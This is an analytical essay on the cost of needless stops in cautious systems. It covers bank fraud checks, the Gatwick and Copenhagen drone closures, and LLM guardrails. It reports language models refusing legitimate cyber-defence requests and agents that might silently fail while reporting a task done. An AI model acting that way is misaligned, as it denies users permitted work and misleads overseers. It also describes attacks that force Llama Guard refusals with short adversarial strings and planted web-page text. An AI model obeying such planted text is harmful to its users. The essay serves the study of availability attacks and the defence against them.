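# How the cost of a false stop gives attackers leverage over cautious AI systems

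## Cautious systems, their fallbacks and attackers who want a stop

When the evidence of danger becomes strong enough, a cautious system gives up its task and switches to a fallback, which may be to stop, refuse, abstain, or hand the decision to a human. Banks and railways have run such systems for generations, and AI developers now build the same behaviour into chatbots and programs that act on a user's behalf. A fallback protects people from harm, but it also lets anyone who can fake the evidence of danger stop the system at will. The attacker's leverage depends on how much a needless stop harms the people who rely on the system and how much money or effort it takes to cause one.

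The fraud check on a bank card is an everyday example of a cautious system. The bank's software estimates how likely each payment is to be fraud, and the bank refuses the payment if the estimate is above a certain level. The level of suspicion at which a system falls back is its caution threshold, t. A lower threshold makes a system more cautious, so a bank that refuses payments at 5% suspicion turns away more of them than a bank that refuses them only at 50%.

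Language models have fallbacks of the same kind. Some developers run a guardrail, a second model that classifies each conversation as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example, and when it labels a request unsafe, the user gets a refusal. Other models produce no separate score. Their developers trained them to refuse certain requests, so the threshold is only implicit in which requests they answer. An agent, which is a program that uses a language model to take actions such as running code or paying invoices, may have a milder fallback, which is to pause and ask a person before taking an irreversible action. The person or trusted policy that an uncertain agent defers to is called its mentor.

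Any such system can go wrong in two ways. Signal detection theory, the mathematical study of decisions from noisy evidence, has standard names for them, and NYU's *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of lecture notes, introduces the names with a radiologist who searches a scan for a tumour. If there is a tumour, the radiologist either reports it (a hit) or overlooks it (a miss). If there is none, the radiologist either reports one anyway (a false alarm) or reports nothing (a correct rejection). For a cautious system the four cases look like this:

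| | Danger is present | Danger is absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System falls back | Justified stop | False alarm, and so a false fallback (cost F) |
| System carries on | Missed danger (cost M) | Normal work |

F, the cost of a false fallback, is everything that anyone loses through one needless stop, including the customer at the till as well as the bank. M is the harm of a missed danger beyond the cost of a justified stop. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless situations in which the system falls back. Lowering t reduces the number of missed dangers but raises the false-alarm rate, unless the evidence separates danger from safety perfectly.

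### The threshold when nobody is attacking

Suppose for now that nobody is trying to trigger or evade the system. The standard approach, set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), is to set t so that the system takes whichever action has the lowest expected cost given the evidence. Let p be the probability of danger in the case at hand.

1. Carrying on costs M if the danger is real and nothing extra if it is not, so its expected cost is p × M.
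2. Falling back costs F if the danger is absent and nothing extra if it is real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
3. Falling back is therefore the cheaper choice when p × M > (1 − p) × F.
4. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) gives p/(1 − p) × M > F.

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of danger. In words: fall back when the odds of danger, times the harm of a missed danger, exceed the cost of a false fallback. Solving for p gives the threshold itself:

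t = F / (F + M)

Elkan illustrates this with a card payment. He supposes the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment (it may prevent further fraud), loses $20 by refusing an honest one (it annoys a customer), loses the whole amount if it approves a fraud, and earns 2% of the amount if it approves an honest payment. For a payment of $1,000, F is $20 of annoyance plus $20 of lost earnings, or $40, and M is $1,000 plus the forgone $20, or $1,020. The threshold is 40/1,060, a little under 4%, so the bank does better to refuse even a payment that is 95% likely to be honest. For a payment of $50, the threshold is about 23%. These figures count only the bank's losses. Including the customer's would raise F and therefore the threshold.

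Odds and probability are easy to confuse. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, in the documentation of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives a threshold of 1/5 for a credit example in which a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs 5. That is correct as odds, but the probability threshold is 1/6. More importantly, according to the same passage, the formula holds if the model is calibrated (about one in ten of the cases it scores at 10% turn out to be dangerous) and the data are representative of future cases. An attacker who picks the cases breaks the second condition, so the formula may no longer hold.

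Engineers often prefer a version that separates the evidence from the background rate of danger. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2011) derive it from the same four costs. Let π₁ be the share of all cases in which danger is present and π₀ the share in which it is absent. The system should fall back when the observed evidence is more than (π₀ × F)/(π₁ × M) times as probable under danger as under safety. Take Elkan's $1,000 payment again and suppose, for illustration, that one payment in a thousand is fraudulent. The factor is 999 × 40/1,020, or about 39. Missing a fraud is expensive, but fraud is so rare that a threshold of 4% suspicion still requires evidence that appears about 39 times as often with fraud as with honest purchases.

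If F is zero, the threshold becomes 0/(0 + M), which is also zero, so any trace of danger justifies a stop. Elkan treats this as a breach of what he calls a reasonableness condition, that a wrong label should always cost more than a right one. He shows that if a false positive costs no more than a correct negative, the best policy is to label everything positive. Under that policy, a bank would refuse every payment and a chatbot would refuse every question, so neither would ever miss a danger.

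Nobody deploys a system like that, so everybody who sets a threshold has in effect given some weight to a needless stop. The formula rearranges to F/M = t/(1 − t), which gives that weight relative to the weight of a missed danger. A system that falls back at 1% suspicion makes sense if a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless stop. Many designers choose t to get a tolerable false-alarm rate on test data, without calculating the F it implies.

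### Why the stop looks nearly free

Part of the reason is an old and successful engineering habit. On a train with air brakes, pressure in a pipe along the carriages holds the brakes off. If a hose bursts, the pressure falls and the brakes come on, so the fault stops the train instead of disabling its brakes. In a lift, an electric current holds the brake open against a spring, so in a power cut the spring clamps the brake shut and holds the car safely in place. Engineers call a design fail-safe if a fault puts the machine in a state where it can't hurt anyone. For a train, a lift or a factory press, that state is standstill. A false stop causes some minutes of delay, while a missed danger may kill people, so F seems negligible compared with M.

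The habit depends on a standstill being harmless, but an aircraft in flight, for example, cannot stop safely. It also depends on stops happening by accident. Hoses burst from wear, at a rate unrelated to how much harm a delay would do that day. Once someone can choose when a stop happens, a small F per stop no longer guarantees a small total.

Bookkeeping also hides F. Elkan discusses a public dataset of German loan applicants that came with a table of costs: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for turning away someone who would have repaid, and zero for each correct decision. He objects that turning an applicant away leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both entries for a refusal must be equal. The missed profit of 1 should instead be entered as a gain from lending to someone who repays. Both versions lead to the same threshold, since F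 is still 1 and M still 5. But Elkan's version shows why a stop looks free to the people who order it. The refusal is entered as zero, and the loss appears only by comparison with a loan the bank never made.

Stopping an AI system has become a recommended response to risk. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how human supervisors should respond when they spot a risk: take over manual control, overwrite a bad output, or stop the system and call in others such as its developers. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a central requirement for high-risk systems. Ditz and colleagues observe that the debate has focused on whether such oversight works and has largely neglected whether it is secure. A needless intervention is a minor inefficiency when the question is whether oversight works, but it matters a good deal more when the question is whether oversight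 is secure.

### The attacker who wants the stop

Most discussion of attacks on safeguards concerns people who want to get past them. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes two attackers with different goals. A virus author wants the virus to pass through a filter and take control of the machine behind it. An unscrupulous merchant wants the filter to mistake a competitor's sales traffic for an intrusion and block it. The merchant only wants the block, which is a forced fallback, meaning a fallback that an attacker deliberately caused.

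The virus author has to keep the evidence of danger below the threshold t, while the merchant has to push it above t. Lowering t makes the virus author's task harder and the merchant's easier, so a designer can't defend against both by making the system more cautious.

In computer security, a system has integrity if attackers can't reach what it protects, and availability if they can't interfere with its normal operation. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, brought this distinction into the study of learning systems. They classified attacks by whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only probes the finished system, how narrow the target is, and whether the attack violates integrity or availability. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, software that watches network traffic for break-ins. An attack on its integrity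 gets an intrusion classed as normal. An attack on its availability causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes effectively unusable. For example, it might reject so many legitimate web connections that the administrator has to switch it off.

Under that wording, a single forced stop would hardly count. By 2010 the group's definition was closer to the merchant's case. The group now described availability attacks as causing denial of service, "usually via false positives", and one of its examples was an attacker who trains a spam filter to block a particular message. The later version fits forced fallbacks much better, because one stop at the right moment may be all the attacker needs.

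The terms have since changed again. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to a system. An integrity violation forces the system to misperform and produce output that serves the attacker. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a separate goal, misuse enablement, for attackers who circumvent the restrictions an owner has placed on a model. Talking a chatbot out of its refusals, the closest modern equivalent of writing a virus, therefore now falls under misuse enablement instead of integrity, while provoking refusals still falls under availability.

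The fit is not perfect, because Vassilev and colleagues include availability attacks that have nothing to do with caution, such as planted text that sends a model into a long and pointless task. For predictive systems such as fraud checks, they also place evasion, which means altering an input at run time to change the verdict, under integrity. Read strictly, altering an honest payment to look fraudulent would therefore be an integrity violation, although it only denies somebody service. Classifying attacks by the attacker's goal avoids this problem. Vassilev and colleagues also give a clear example of a forced fallback. An attacker who controls a web page that a chatbot will read can plant a statement there that the chatbot is not allowed to use its search tool, which deprives the legitimate user of the tool.

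*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) describes an attack that exploits a guardrail's false positives, whereas a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developers forbade, exploits its false negatives. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, adding a harmless-looking string of about 30 characters led Llama Guard 3 to block over 97% of ordinary requests. The attacker needed the guardrail's parameters, which are public in this case, and a way to alter the template that the victim's software wraps around each request. Somebody with that much access could break the software instead. Zhang and colleagues argue that a run of refusals is less conspicuous than a shutdown, which is plausible, but their figure measures the guardrail's fragility more than how often such attacks will happen.

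Attackers can also exploit a fallback that hands over to a human. In Ditz and colleagues' data-flow diagram of human oversight, users can report problems directly to the overseers, who can send the AI system a command to shut down. A false report can therefore stop the system if an overseer believes it. The likely attackers they name include criminals who target high-risk AI systems for ransom and governments that attack another country's infrastructure. Either may gain as much from stopping a system as from controlling it.

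## What a false fallback costs, and when a fallback counts as false

Operators rarely add up F, the cost of a false fallback, partly because several parties bear it at different times. Most of it falls into five parts.

| Part of F | What it covers | Who usually bears it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost work | What the system would have produced during the stop | The operator |
| Restart | The effort of getting from standstill back to normal running, including any checks before the system may resume | The operator and its staff |
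| Dependents' losses | What customers and others who relied on the system lose because it stopped | The dependents, less whatever the operator makes good |
| New hazards | Dangers that exist only because the system stopped | Whoever happens to be exposed |
| Simultaneous stops | The extra loss when many copies stop together, compared with the same number of separate stops | Everyone who counted on one copy to stand in for another |

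It is easy to count the same loss twice. A refund moves a loss from the customer to the operator but doesn't change F. If a bank refuses an honest purchase, the shop loses a sale but the customer keeps the money, so the net loss is the shop's profit on the sale plus whatever the purchase was worth to the customer beyond its price.

The lost work may be the smallest part of the harm from a false fallback. Suppose an AI agent is moving a company's customer records from one database to another and stops halfway because something looks suspicious. Perhaps an hour of work is lost, but restarting takes longer because someone has to find out which records had already moved. Meanwhile the company has two incomplete databases, and staff who mistake either for the full one may make errors they wouldn't have made if the agent had never started.

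Simultaneous stops matter because people rely on substitutes. A customer whose card fails can usually try another, but if every bank ran the same fraud check and it misfired at all of them, the other cards would fail too. Copies of one AI model share their training and often their guardrail, so an input that makes one copy refuse will probably make the others refuse too.

### Who paid for the Gatwick closure

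On the evening of 19 December 2018, a security officer reported two drones at London's Gatwick Airport, and the airport closed its only runway, stopping flights for 30 hours. Sussex Police found that this disrupted 1,000 flights, including diversions and cancellations, and affected more than 140,000 passengers, FlightGlobal reported.

The firmest financial figure is easyJet's own, a loss of £15 million. According to ITV News' *EasyJet takes £15m hit from Gatwick drone chaos* (2019), the airline cancelled more than 400 flights, lost £5 million in revenue and spent an extra £10 million on customer welfare, because European rules require airlines to give stranded passengers meals, accommodation and alternative transport. The Independent's *Gatwick drone disruption cost over £50m* put the average cost at £122 for each of easyJet's 82,000 affected passengers.

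Estimates for the whole incident are much less certain. The Independent assumed that other airlines had suffered in proportion to easyJet, which gave £35 million to £40 million for all carriers. It added the airport's lost revenue, at least £15 million and perhaps twice that, and arrived at £50 million to £70 million. The airline total depends on whether one scales by flights or by passengers. EasyJet had about 40% of the affected flights, which gives £37.5 million for all carriers, but nearly 60% of the affected passengers, which gives only about £26 million.

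The total also leaves out losses to everyone except the airlines and the airport. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority classed the closure as an extraordinary circumstance, so the airlines owed passengers care but no compensation for their time. If each passenger lost ten hours and valued an hour at £10 (both figures are invented), passengers would have lost £14 million, nearly as much as easyJet. More Radio reported that the police operation and investigation cost £790,000. Police also arrested two local drone enthusiasts, held them for almost 36 hours and released them without charge, and later paid them £200,000.

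The airport alone decides whether to close its runway to arriving aircraft, according to *Drone disruption at Gatwick* (2017), which the air traffic control provider NATS published after a closure that year, shorter than the one in 2018. NATS added that the 2017 closure had seriously disrupted air traffic over southern England, beyond the halted arrivals. Aircraft that can't land have to hold or divert, which is the sort of new hazard a stop can create. By The Independent's figures, the airport bore between a quarter and a half of the industry's loss in 2018, and a smaller share of F once the costs to passengers and police are included.

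A party that bears only part of F can still choose the right threshold, provided it bears the same part of M, the harm of a missed danger. Let a be its share of F and b its share of M. The threshold that is cheapest for the party itself is then

t = aF / (aF + bM)

If a equals b, the shares cancel and the formula gives the same t as before. If a is smaller than b, the threshold is too low. For example, if F is 100 and M is 900, the right threshold is 10%, but a party that bears 30% of F and all of M would do best for itself by falling back at 30/930, or about 3% suspicion.

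It is hard to say whether an airport bears a larger share of the harm from a false stop or from a crash, because most of the harm falls on others in both cases. The imbalance is clearer for a company that offers a chatbot. A needless refusal wastes the user's time, and the company may never hear of it, while a harmful answer may be reported in the newspapers under the company's name. Competition pushes companies the other way, because users who get too many refusals can switch to another model.

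Gatwick's later spending suggests that the airport had given too little weight to a closure, or had thought one unlikely. In *Drone related incidents*, the law firm Collyer Bristow cited press reports that the airport spent £5 million on counter-drone technology after Christmas, and asked why airports had put off such purchases. The £5 million is a third of the lowest estimate of the airport's losses from that one closure, though the comparison is easy to make in hindsight.

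### Why the tenth stop doesn't cost the same as the first

In practice, each stop changes the cost F of the next one. If Fᵢ is the cost of the i-th stop, then n stops cost F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ. These terms may differ, so ten stops do not necessarily cost ten times as much as one.

Later stops do less harm when people have already made other arrangements. Gatwick closed its runway again at 17:30 on 21 December, after another suspected sighting, and reopened it 53 minutes later. By then many travellers had gone home or rebooked and the timetable was already in disorder, so the pause probably caused less disruption than the first hour of a surprise closure. Similarly, someone whose chatbot keeps refusing a certain kind of question learns to look up the answer elsewhere.

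Later stops do more damage when earlier ones have used up the reserves. An airline can absorb an hour's delay, but if the delay lasts into the night, it has to pay for hotel rooms, and if crews use up their permitted working hours, it also loses some of the next day's flights. Patience is also a reserve, and the false alarm that finally makes Barreno and colleagues' administrator switch off the intrusion detector does far more damage than the ones before it, because the detector can no longer catch any later break-ins.

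Stops can also cause further stops. Each time Gatwick prepared to reopen on 20 December, somebody reported another drone, and the chief constable of Sussex conceded that some of the later sightings may have been of a police drone. If so, the first decision to close caused some of the later closure time.

Danish airports had a series of stops in the autumn of 2025. Copenhagen Airport suspended flights on the night of 22 September after reports of drones, and Oslo's airport closed the same night. Officials estimated that the two closures disrupted 20,000 passengers, a seventh of the number affected at Gatwick, according to *Drone sightings close Copenhagen and Oslo airports*, a fact-check by the European Broadcasting Union's Spotlight. The BBC (2025) reported that at least 35 flights bound for Copenhagen had diverted. Simultaneous closures make diversions harder because each one leaves fewer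 open airports for diverted aircraft.

Within days, Aalborg's airport also closed, the Danish air force's main fighter base suspended operations, and the government temporarily banned civil drone flights. Omni's *Danska drönarlarm varken bekräftade eller avfärdade* (2026) reports the Aalborg closure and the ban. The official reason for the ban was an upcoming EU summit in Copenhagen, so only part of its cost can be attributed to the closures. Still, commercial drone pilots lost work partly because of incidents at airports they had never been near. Munich's airport also suspended flights after drone reports in early October.

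The harm from a false stop depends partly on when it happens. Gatwick's 30-hour closure fell in its busiest week of the winter for outbound departures, and would have stranded fewer people in early February. Because an attacker can choose a time like the week before Christmas, an F averaged over accidental stops is too low for deliberate ones.

### Refusals when nobody is attacking the model

F is the cost of a single stop. The yearly cost of caution also depends on how often the system stops needlessly. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measures this for AI models with users who badly needed the help. It analyses 2,390 requests that student teams put to language models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which the students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The attackers targeted the students' systems and weren't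 trying to make the models refuse, so these are benign data, meaning data collected while nobody was trying to trigger or evade the system under study.

The three models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%. All three came out in 2024, so these rates may not hold for current models.

Campbell (2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary on Scale AI's website, and adds that degraded answers would push the rate higher. But in the paper, the 12.2% already includes flat refusals, refusals with an explanation or a referral to a professional, and generic answers with no usable detail. The rate of outright refusal is therefore at most 12.2%.

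The count is also probably too high. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals with software that searches for stock phrases, such as an apology followed by "I can't". When three of them labelled 200 responses by hand, the software classed 50% as refusals and the human majority only 35%. The 12.2% shouldn't be reduced in the same proportion, though, because the 200 responses can't have been typical. They were supposedly a random sample, but the software flagged refusals in them at about four times the rate in the full set.

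Refusals were most common in the most urgent work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means tightening a computer's settings to give intruders fewer ways in. They refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response. They refused no requests about analysing logs, which rarely requires an attacker's vocabulary.

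Requests that contained one of eleven attack words, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times as often as the rest, which were refused 11.2% of the time. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, so only about one request in twenty can have contained such a word, and those requests account for roughly 40 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but they contain different requests, so part of the gap may come from what the students were asking for. A classifier given only whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authorisation predicted refusals barely better than chance, while one that used a numerical summary of the request's whole meaning did much better.

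The models refused students more often when they said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or similar credentials, and 11.6% of those that didn't. This finding has better support than the one about vocabulary, because Campbell and colleagues also had the same requests rewritten without the credentials, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to treat such claims as a common trick.

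None of this measures the loss per refusal. The paper mentions a comparison between each team's refusal rate and its score in the competition but reports no result, so nobody can tell whether any team lost points because of refusals. A student who gets a refusal can rephrase the request in a minute. Campbell and colleagues argue that an autonomous agent is worse off, because it may fail silently and report the task complete while the system stays exposed. A small loss of work would then become a new hazard, as it would if a refusal to analyse a file let malware through.

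In one refused request, a student in a sanctioned contest wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, to train competitors. Anyone who saw only the request would have had trouble telling it from the start of a break-in. Campbell and colleagues count the refusal as a mistake, but whether it was one depends on what counts as a "false" refusal.

### When a fallback is false

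A fallback is false if the danger it guards against was absent. This depends on the facts, not on how things looked at the time, so the refusal of the password program was false even if it was sensible on the evidence. Denmark's justice minister, Nicolai Wammen, relied on the same distinction when he defended the reaction to the drone reports, arguing that the lack of proof didn't make it wrong to have taken them very seriously (EFE, *La Policía no halla pruebas de que drones provocaran cierre del aeropuerto*, 2026). He may well be right about the decision, but passengers lose as much from a reasonable decision as from a foolish one, so F is the same.

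If an attacker fakes a signal when there is no danger, the resulting fallback is both forced and false under the definition, and F is the full cost of the stop. For example, somebody may phone an airport and invent a drone, or broadcast a fake stop signal to trains, as happened in Poland in 2023.

Whether a fallback is false is less clear when the fake signal is itself a sign of danger. Suppose an intruder in a company's network sends fake fraud alarms that make a payment agent stop. Every payment was honest, but the alarms are evidence of an intruder. On a narrow reading, the agent guards against fraudulent payments, so the fallback was false and F is the full cost of the stop. On a broad reading, the agent guards against hostile interference, so the stop was justified and F does not apply.

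The broad reading is too broad, because every forced fallback has an attacker behind it by definition, so none could count as false. F would be zero in the very cases where someone inflicts the loss on purpose. A company whose agent stopped every day at a stranger's command could report no false fallbacks.

It works better to ask what the stop prevented. Let C be the full cost of the stop, q the probability that the intruder would otherwise have done harm that the stop prevented, and L the size of that harm. The net loss is C − q × L. Suppose the stop costs £10,000 and the possible harm is £100,000. If q is 5%, the stop prevented an expected £5,000 of harm, so the net loss is £5,000. If q is 20%, the stop was worth more than it cost, although it happened for the wrong reason. If the intruder can do nothing except send alarms, q is zero and the narrow reading is correct. L should leave out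 any harm that a cheaper response would have prevented. For example, an alert to the security staff might have exposed the intruder without halting payments.

New drone reports kept arriving as Gatwick prepared to reopen, so the police suspected that the culprit might have access to the airport's radar or communications. Such access would have been a reason to stop flights even if every sighting had been a hoax.

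Whether an AI agent's fallback counts as false can depend on how the designer defines the danger. Prompt injection is text planted where a model will read it, such as on a web page, and written to pass as an instruction. Suppose a guardrail stops an agent at a page containing a planted instruction that would have done no harm. The stop is correct if the guardrail is meant to detect planted instructions, but false if it is meant to prevent the harm from obeying them. A designer can therefore lower the reported false-alarm rate by defining the danger more broadly, without changing the software or what users lose when it stops.

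### Stops that nobody can classify

Sometimes nobody learns whether the danger was real. Sussex Police concluded from corroborated witness statements that at least two drones had flown at Gatwick. They counted 129 reports, 109 of them from credible witnesses such as a pilot and airport police, and ruled out 96 people of interest before running out of leads, according to BBC News' *Gatwick Airport drone attack*. They received no photograph or video of a drone. The security expert Bruce Schneier at first treated the closure as a real attack, but later added a note to *Drone Denial-of-Service Attack against Gatwick Airport* (2018) that perhaps there had never been a drone.

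Five years later, it was still unsettled whether the drones had been real. A reader complained to IPSO, a British press regulator, that a newspaper had presented them as real after others had "debunked" them. In *20685-23 Adams v* (2024), IPSO noted conflicting accounts, found that the complainant couldn't substantiate the debunking, and accepted that the article had made clear that the sightings were unverified. The article reported 170 sightings, 115 of them credible, while the police had earlier reported 129, 109 of them credible, so the number of reports is also unsettled.

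The Danish account changed more sharply. The day after Copenhagen Airport closed, police announced that a skilled pilot had flown two to three large drones over it, according to Associated Press' *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025). EBU Spotlight's fact-checkers judged that videos showed drones in the vicinity. Reuters' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026) reports that police could neither confirm nor rule out drone activity after a nine-month investigation. The remaining evidence was witness accounts and isolated radar echoes, according to Omni. Police elsewhere in Denmark had confirmed no drone in more than 7,000 reports, and chief inspector Søren Thomassen admitted that the police hadn't stated their reservations clearly enough at the time, according to EFE. The armed forces did conclude that drones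 had flown over military sites that September, which makes drones at the airport somewhat more plausible but doesn't show that any were there.

If such a stop counts as false until somebody proves the danger, its whole cost is recorded as a loss from false fallbacks. If it counts as justified until somebody disproves the danger, none of the cost is. A third method weights the cost by the remaining doubt. If p is the probability that the danger was real and C is the cost of the stop, the expected loss from needless stopping is (1 − p) × C. Using The Independent's figure of £50 million to £70 million for Gatwick, someone who is 90% sure that there was a drone would record £5 million to £7 million, and someone who is only 10% sure would record £45 million to £63 million. Weighting is the fairest of these methods, but it requires a judgement of p, and the people best placed to make it are often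 those who ordered the stop.

Every fallback has this problem, because stopping prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Likewise, when a chatbot refuses, nobody finds out what the user would have done with the answer. People therefore tend to discover missed dangers but not needless stops. A designer who leaves the unresolved cases out of the false-alarm rate will usually get a reassuringly low figure, and may set a lower threshold for stopping than the true rate would justify. Campbell and colleagues could avoid this problem only because every request came from a contest whose participants had permission to be there.

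## What it costs an attacker to trigger a fallback

A needless stop may cost its victims millions and still attract no attackers, if causing one is expensive enough. The trigger cost, k, is the attacker's expected cost of causing one fallback by the cheapest available route. It covers time and risk as well as money. The cost of any one route has four parts:

cost of a route = D/n + A + c/s + g × P

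- D is the cost of preparation, such as writing a program or buying equipment, and n is the number of fallbacks the attacker gets out of it.
- A is the cost of access per fallback, meaning whatever it takes to put fake evidence where the system will read it.
- c is the cost of one attempt, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- g is the chance of getting caught for each fallback, and P is the penalty, which may be a prison sentence or only a closed account.

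An attacker who succeeds one time in four needs four attempts on average, so the expected cost of triggering a fallback is c/s, where c is the cost of one attempt and s is its chance of success. This assumes that a failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt. A failed hoax call may put the staff on their guard, which would make later calls less likely to work and the expected cost higher than c/s.

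Suppose somebody wants to stop a company's payment agent. They could forge supplier emails that look like fraud, or phone the accounts office, which can halt the agent, and claim that hackers have taken over an account.

| | Forged emails | Phone call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation (D/n) | £2,000 / 50 = £40 | £0 |
| Access (A) | £10 | £0 |
| Attempts (c/s) | £3 / 0.3 = £10 | £5 / 0.1 = £50 |
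| Expected penalty (g × P) | 1% × £5,000 = £50 | 4% × £5,000 = £200 |
| Total | £110 | £250 |

The emails are cheaper, so k is £110. If the company blocked forged emails completely, k would rise only to £250, because the attacker would phone instead. Blocking the cheapest route therefore raises the attacker's cost only by the difference between that route and the next cheapest.

The result also depends on who is attacking, so a figure for k means little without a description of the attacker. Someone who wants a single stop can't spread the £2,000 over 50 stops, so the emails would cost £2,070 and k would be £250, the cost of the phone call. For someone beyond the reach of the police, P is close to zero, so the totals fall to £60 and £50, and k is £50.

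### How the trigger cost varies with the threshold

Designers who worry about forced fallbacks may want to raise the caution threshold, t, which determines how strong the fake evidence has to be. Changing t hardly affects access or the risk of getting caught, but it does affect the other parts of the formula.

The rule for setting thresholds without attackers also determines how strong evidence must be to trigger a fallback. At threshold t, the evidence must be more than (π₀/π₁) × t/(1 − t) times as probable under danger as under safety, where π₀/π₁ is the ratio of safe cases to dangerous ones. The money and effort an attacker needs to fake evidence that strong depend on the kind of evidence.

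In some systems the cost rises steadily. A fraud check may add up many small clues, such as an unusual hour, a new address or a foreign shop. Suppose, using invented figures, that one payment in a thousand is fraudulent and each clue triples the odds of fraud.

| Threshold t | Required strength of evidence | Clues the attacker must fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10 | 3 |
| 10% | 111 | 5 |
| 50% | 999 | 7 |
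| 90% | 8,991 | 9 |

Raising the threshold from 1% to 90% makes the required evidence about 900 times as strong, but the attacker only has to fake nine clues instead of three, because each clue multiplies the odds. At £2 a clue, the attempt costs £18 instead of £6. A higher threshold also makes the system miss more real fraud. For example, a fraud with five clues would trigger a stop at a threshold of 10% but not at 50%.

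In other systems the cost jumps, because above a certain threshold the attacker needs a new kind of evidence. If an airport closes its runway on the word of a few witnesses, anyone with a phone can trigger a closure. If the airport also requires a radar track, more phone calls won't help, and the attacker has to fly a real drone or break into the radar. The trigger cost rises from the price of a call to the price of a drone and a serious risk of arrest. Raising the threshold between such jumps gains almost nothing, so a designer would do best to set t just above a jump. However, if the radar misses small drones, the airport would stay open during some real incursions.

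Raising the threshold for a stop does not always make an attack harder. A replayed recording of an alarm, or a fake radio stop signal like the one sent to Polish trains, is the same signal that a real emergency would produce. If the threshold is low enough for the real signal to stop the system, the copy will stop it too.

Raising the threshold t can make this attacker fail more often, but the system then misses real dangers at the same rate. Let h(t) be the hit rate, the share of genuine dangers at which the system falls back. If the attacker's fakes are as varied as genuine dangers and look just like them, an attempt succeeds with probability s = h(t). Suppose a higher threshold halves the hit rate from 90% to 45%. The attacker's cost per success, c/s, doubles, which is little deterrent if an attempt costs pennies, and the system now misses 55% of genuine dangers. An attacker who copies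 only the strongest genuine signals would still succeed about as often as before.

### Evidence that anyone can copy

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) defines this kind of evidence precisely, but it treats the reverse case, in which attackers imitate harmless users to get a dangerous answer. An attacker who wants to force a fallback fakes signs of danger to get a refusal.

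In the paper's running example, the same analysis of a software flaw can help an authorised tester or an intruder. A safeguard must decide before anyone uses the answer, based only on the request, the stated purpose and the replies to any checking questions. This evidence is copyable if an attacker can produce the whole exchange with the same probabilities as a legitimate user, or arbitrarily close to them. The paper proves that when evidence is copyable, extra questions and randomised decisions cannot make a safeguard do better in the worst case than one that ignores the exchange and treats everyone alike. If every useful answer also has some malicious use, the safeguard must either give attackers some help or give legitimate users none.

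The paper also covers imperfect copies. It measures the difference between the attacker's evidence and the genuine article by their total variation distance, δ, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. The inequality behind its bound applies just as well to fake dangers. Falling back is an event, so the attacker's chance of success can't be more than δ below the system's hit rate:

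s ≥ h(t) − δ

Suppose the system catches 95% of genuine dangers and the fakes differ from them by 0.2. Each fake then triggers a fallback at least 75% of the time. To reduce that chance to 10%, the designer would have to let the system miss at least 70% of genuine dangers. This is true of any rule that decides from the same evidence, not just a threshold.

The paper's remedy is a trusted credential, a signal that attackers can't freely obtain and that helps predict how someone will use the answer. A typed claim doesn't qualify. As an example, the paper cites Anthropic's report of intruders who falsely claimed to work for a legitimate security organisation.

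Credentials only partly protect against forced fallbacks. A company can require a digital signature on any command to stop its system, which makes the command much harder to forge because an attacker has to steal a key. But much evidence of danger is unsigned because it comes from strangers, such as a passer-by who sees smoke, or from the danger itself, such as an intruder's activity. A system that acted only on authenticated alarms would ignore this evidence, so it would also miss real dangers.

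### When access is the expensive part

Guardrails for language models rely on text as evidence, and text is very easy to copy. Zhang and colleagues found a short string that made Llama Guard 3 block most harmless requests. They started with openly dangerous sentences from a public test set, and the best of these already triggered the guardrail when attached to most harmless requests. Optimisation then mainly made the text shorter and less obvious. Their method produced strings of about 40 characters, compared with about 179 for an older method in the same setting.

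Preparation therefore took little computing power. With the default settings, a run of 50 rounds takes roughly 19,000 short classifications, which a single graphics card can handle. The attacker can also reuse the resulting string, which worked about equally well on maths problems, programming tasks and general questions. Once the string is in the template for the victim's requests, each request the victim sends is another attempt, with no further work or spending by the attacker.

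Getting the triggering text into a victim's prompts is harder than computing it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker might exploit a flaw in the victim's software, trick the user into adopting a doctored template, or take over one component of a larger system. They examine AnythingLLM, a program for building chat applications, for which a public database listed 46 vulnerabilities, most involving unauthorised access to files. They did not break into any software, so they have no figure for the cost of access, but it surely exceeds the cost of the computing.

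The attacker also needs to know something about the target. The ranges below come from strings in different positions in the request, and in each case the attacker could already alter the template.

| What the attacker has | Target | Harmless requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The guardrail's parameters | Llama Guard 3 | 83.5% to 98.8% |
| Only its responses to queries | Llama Guard 3 | 51.3% to 86.6% |
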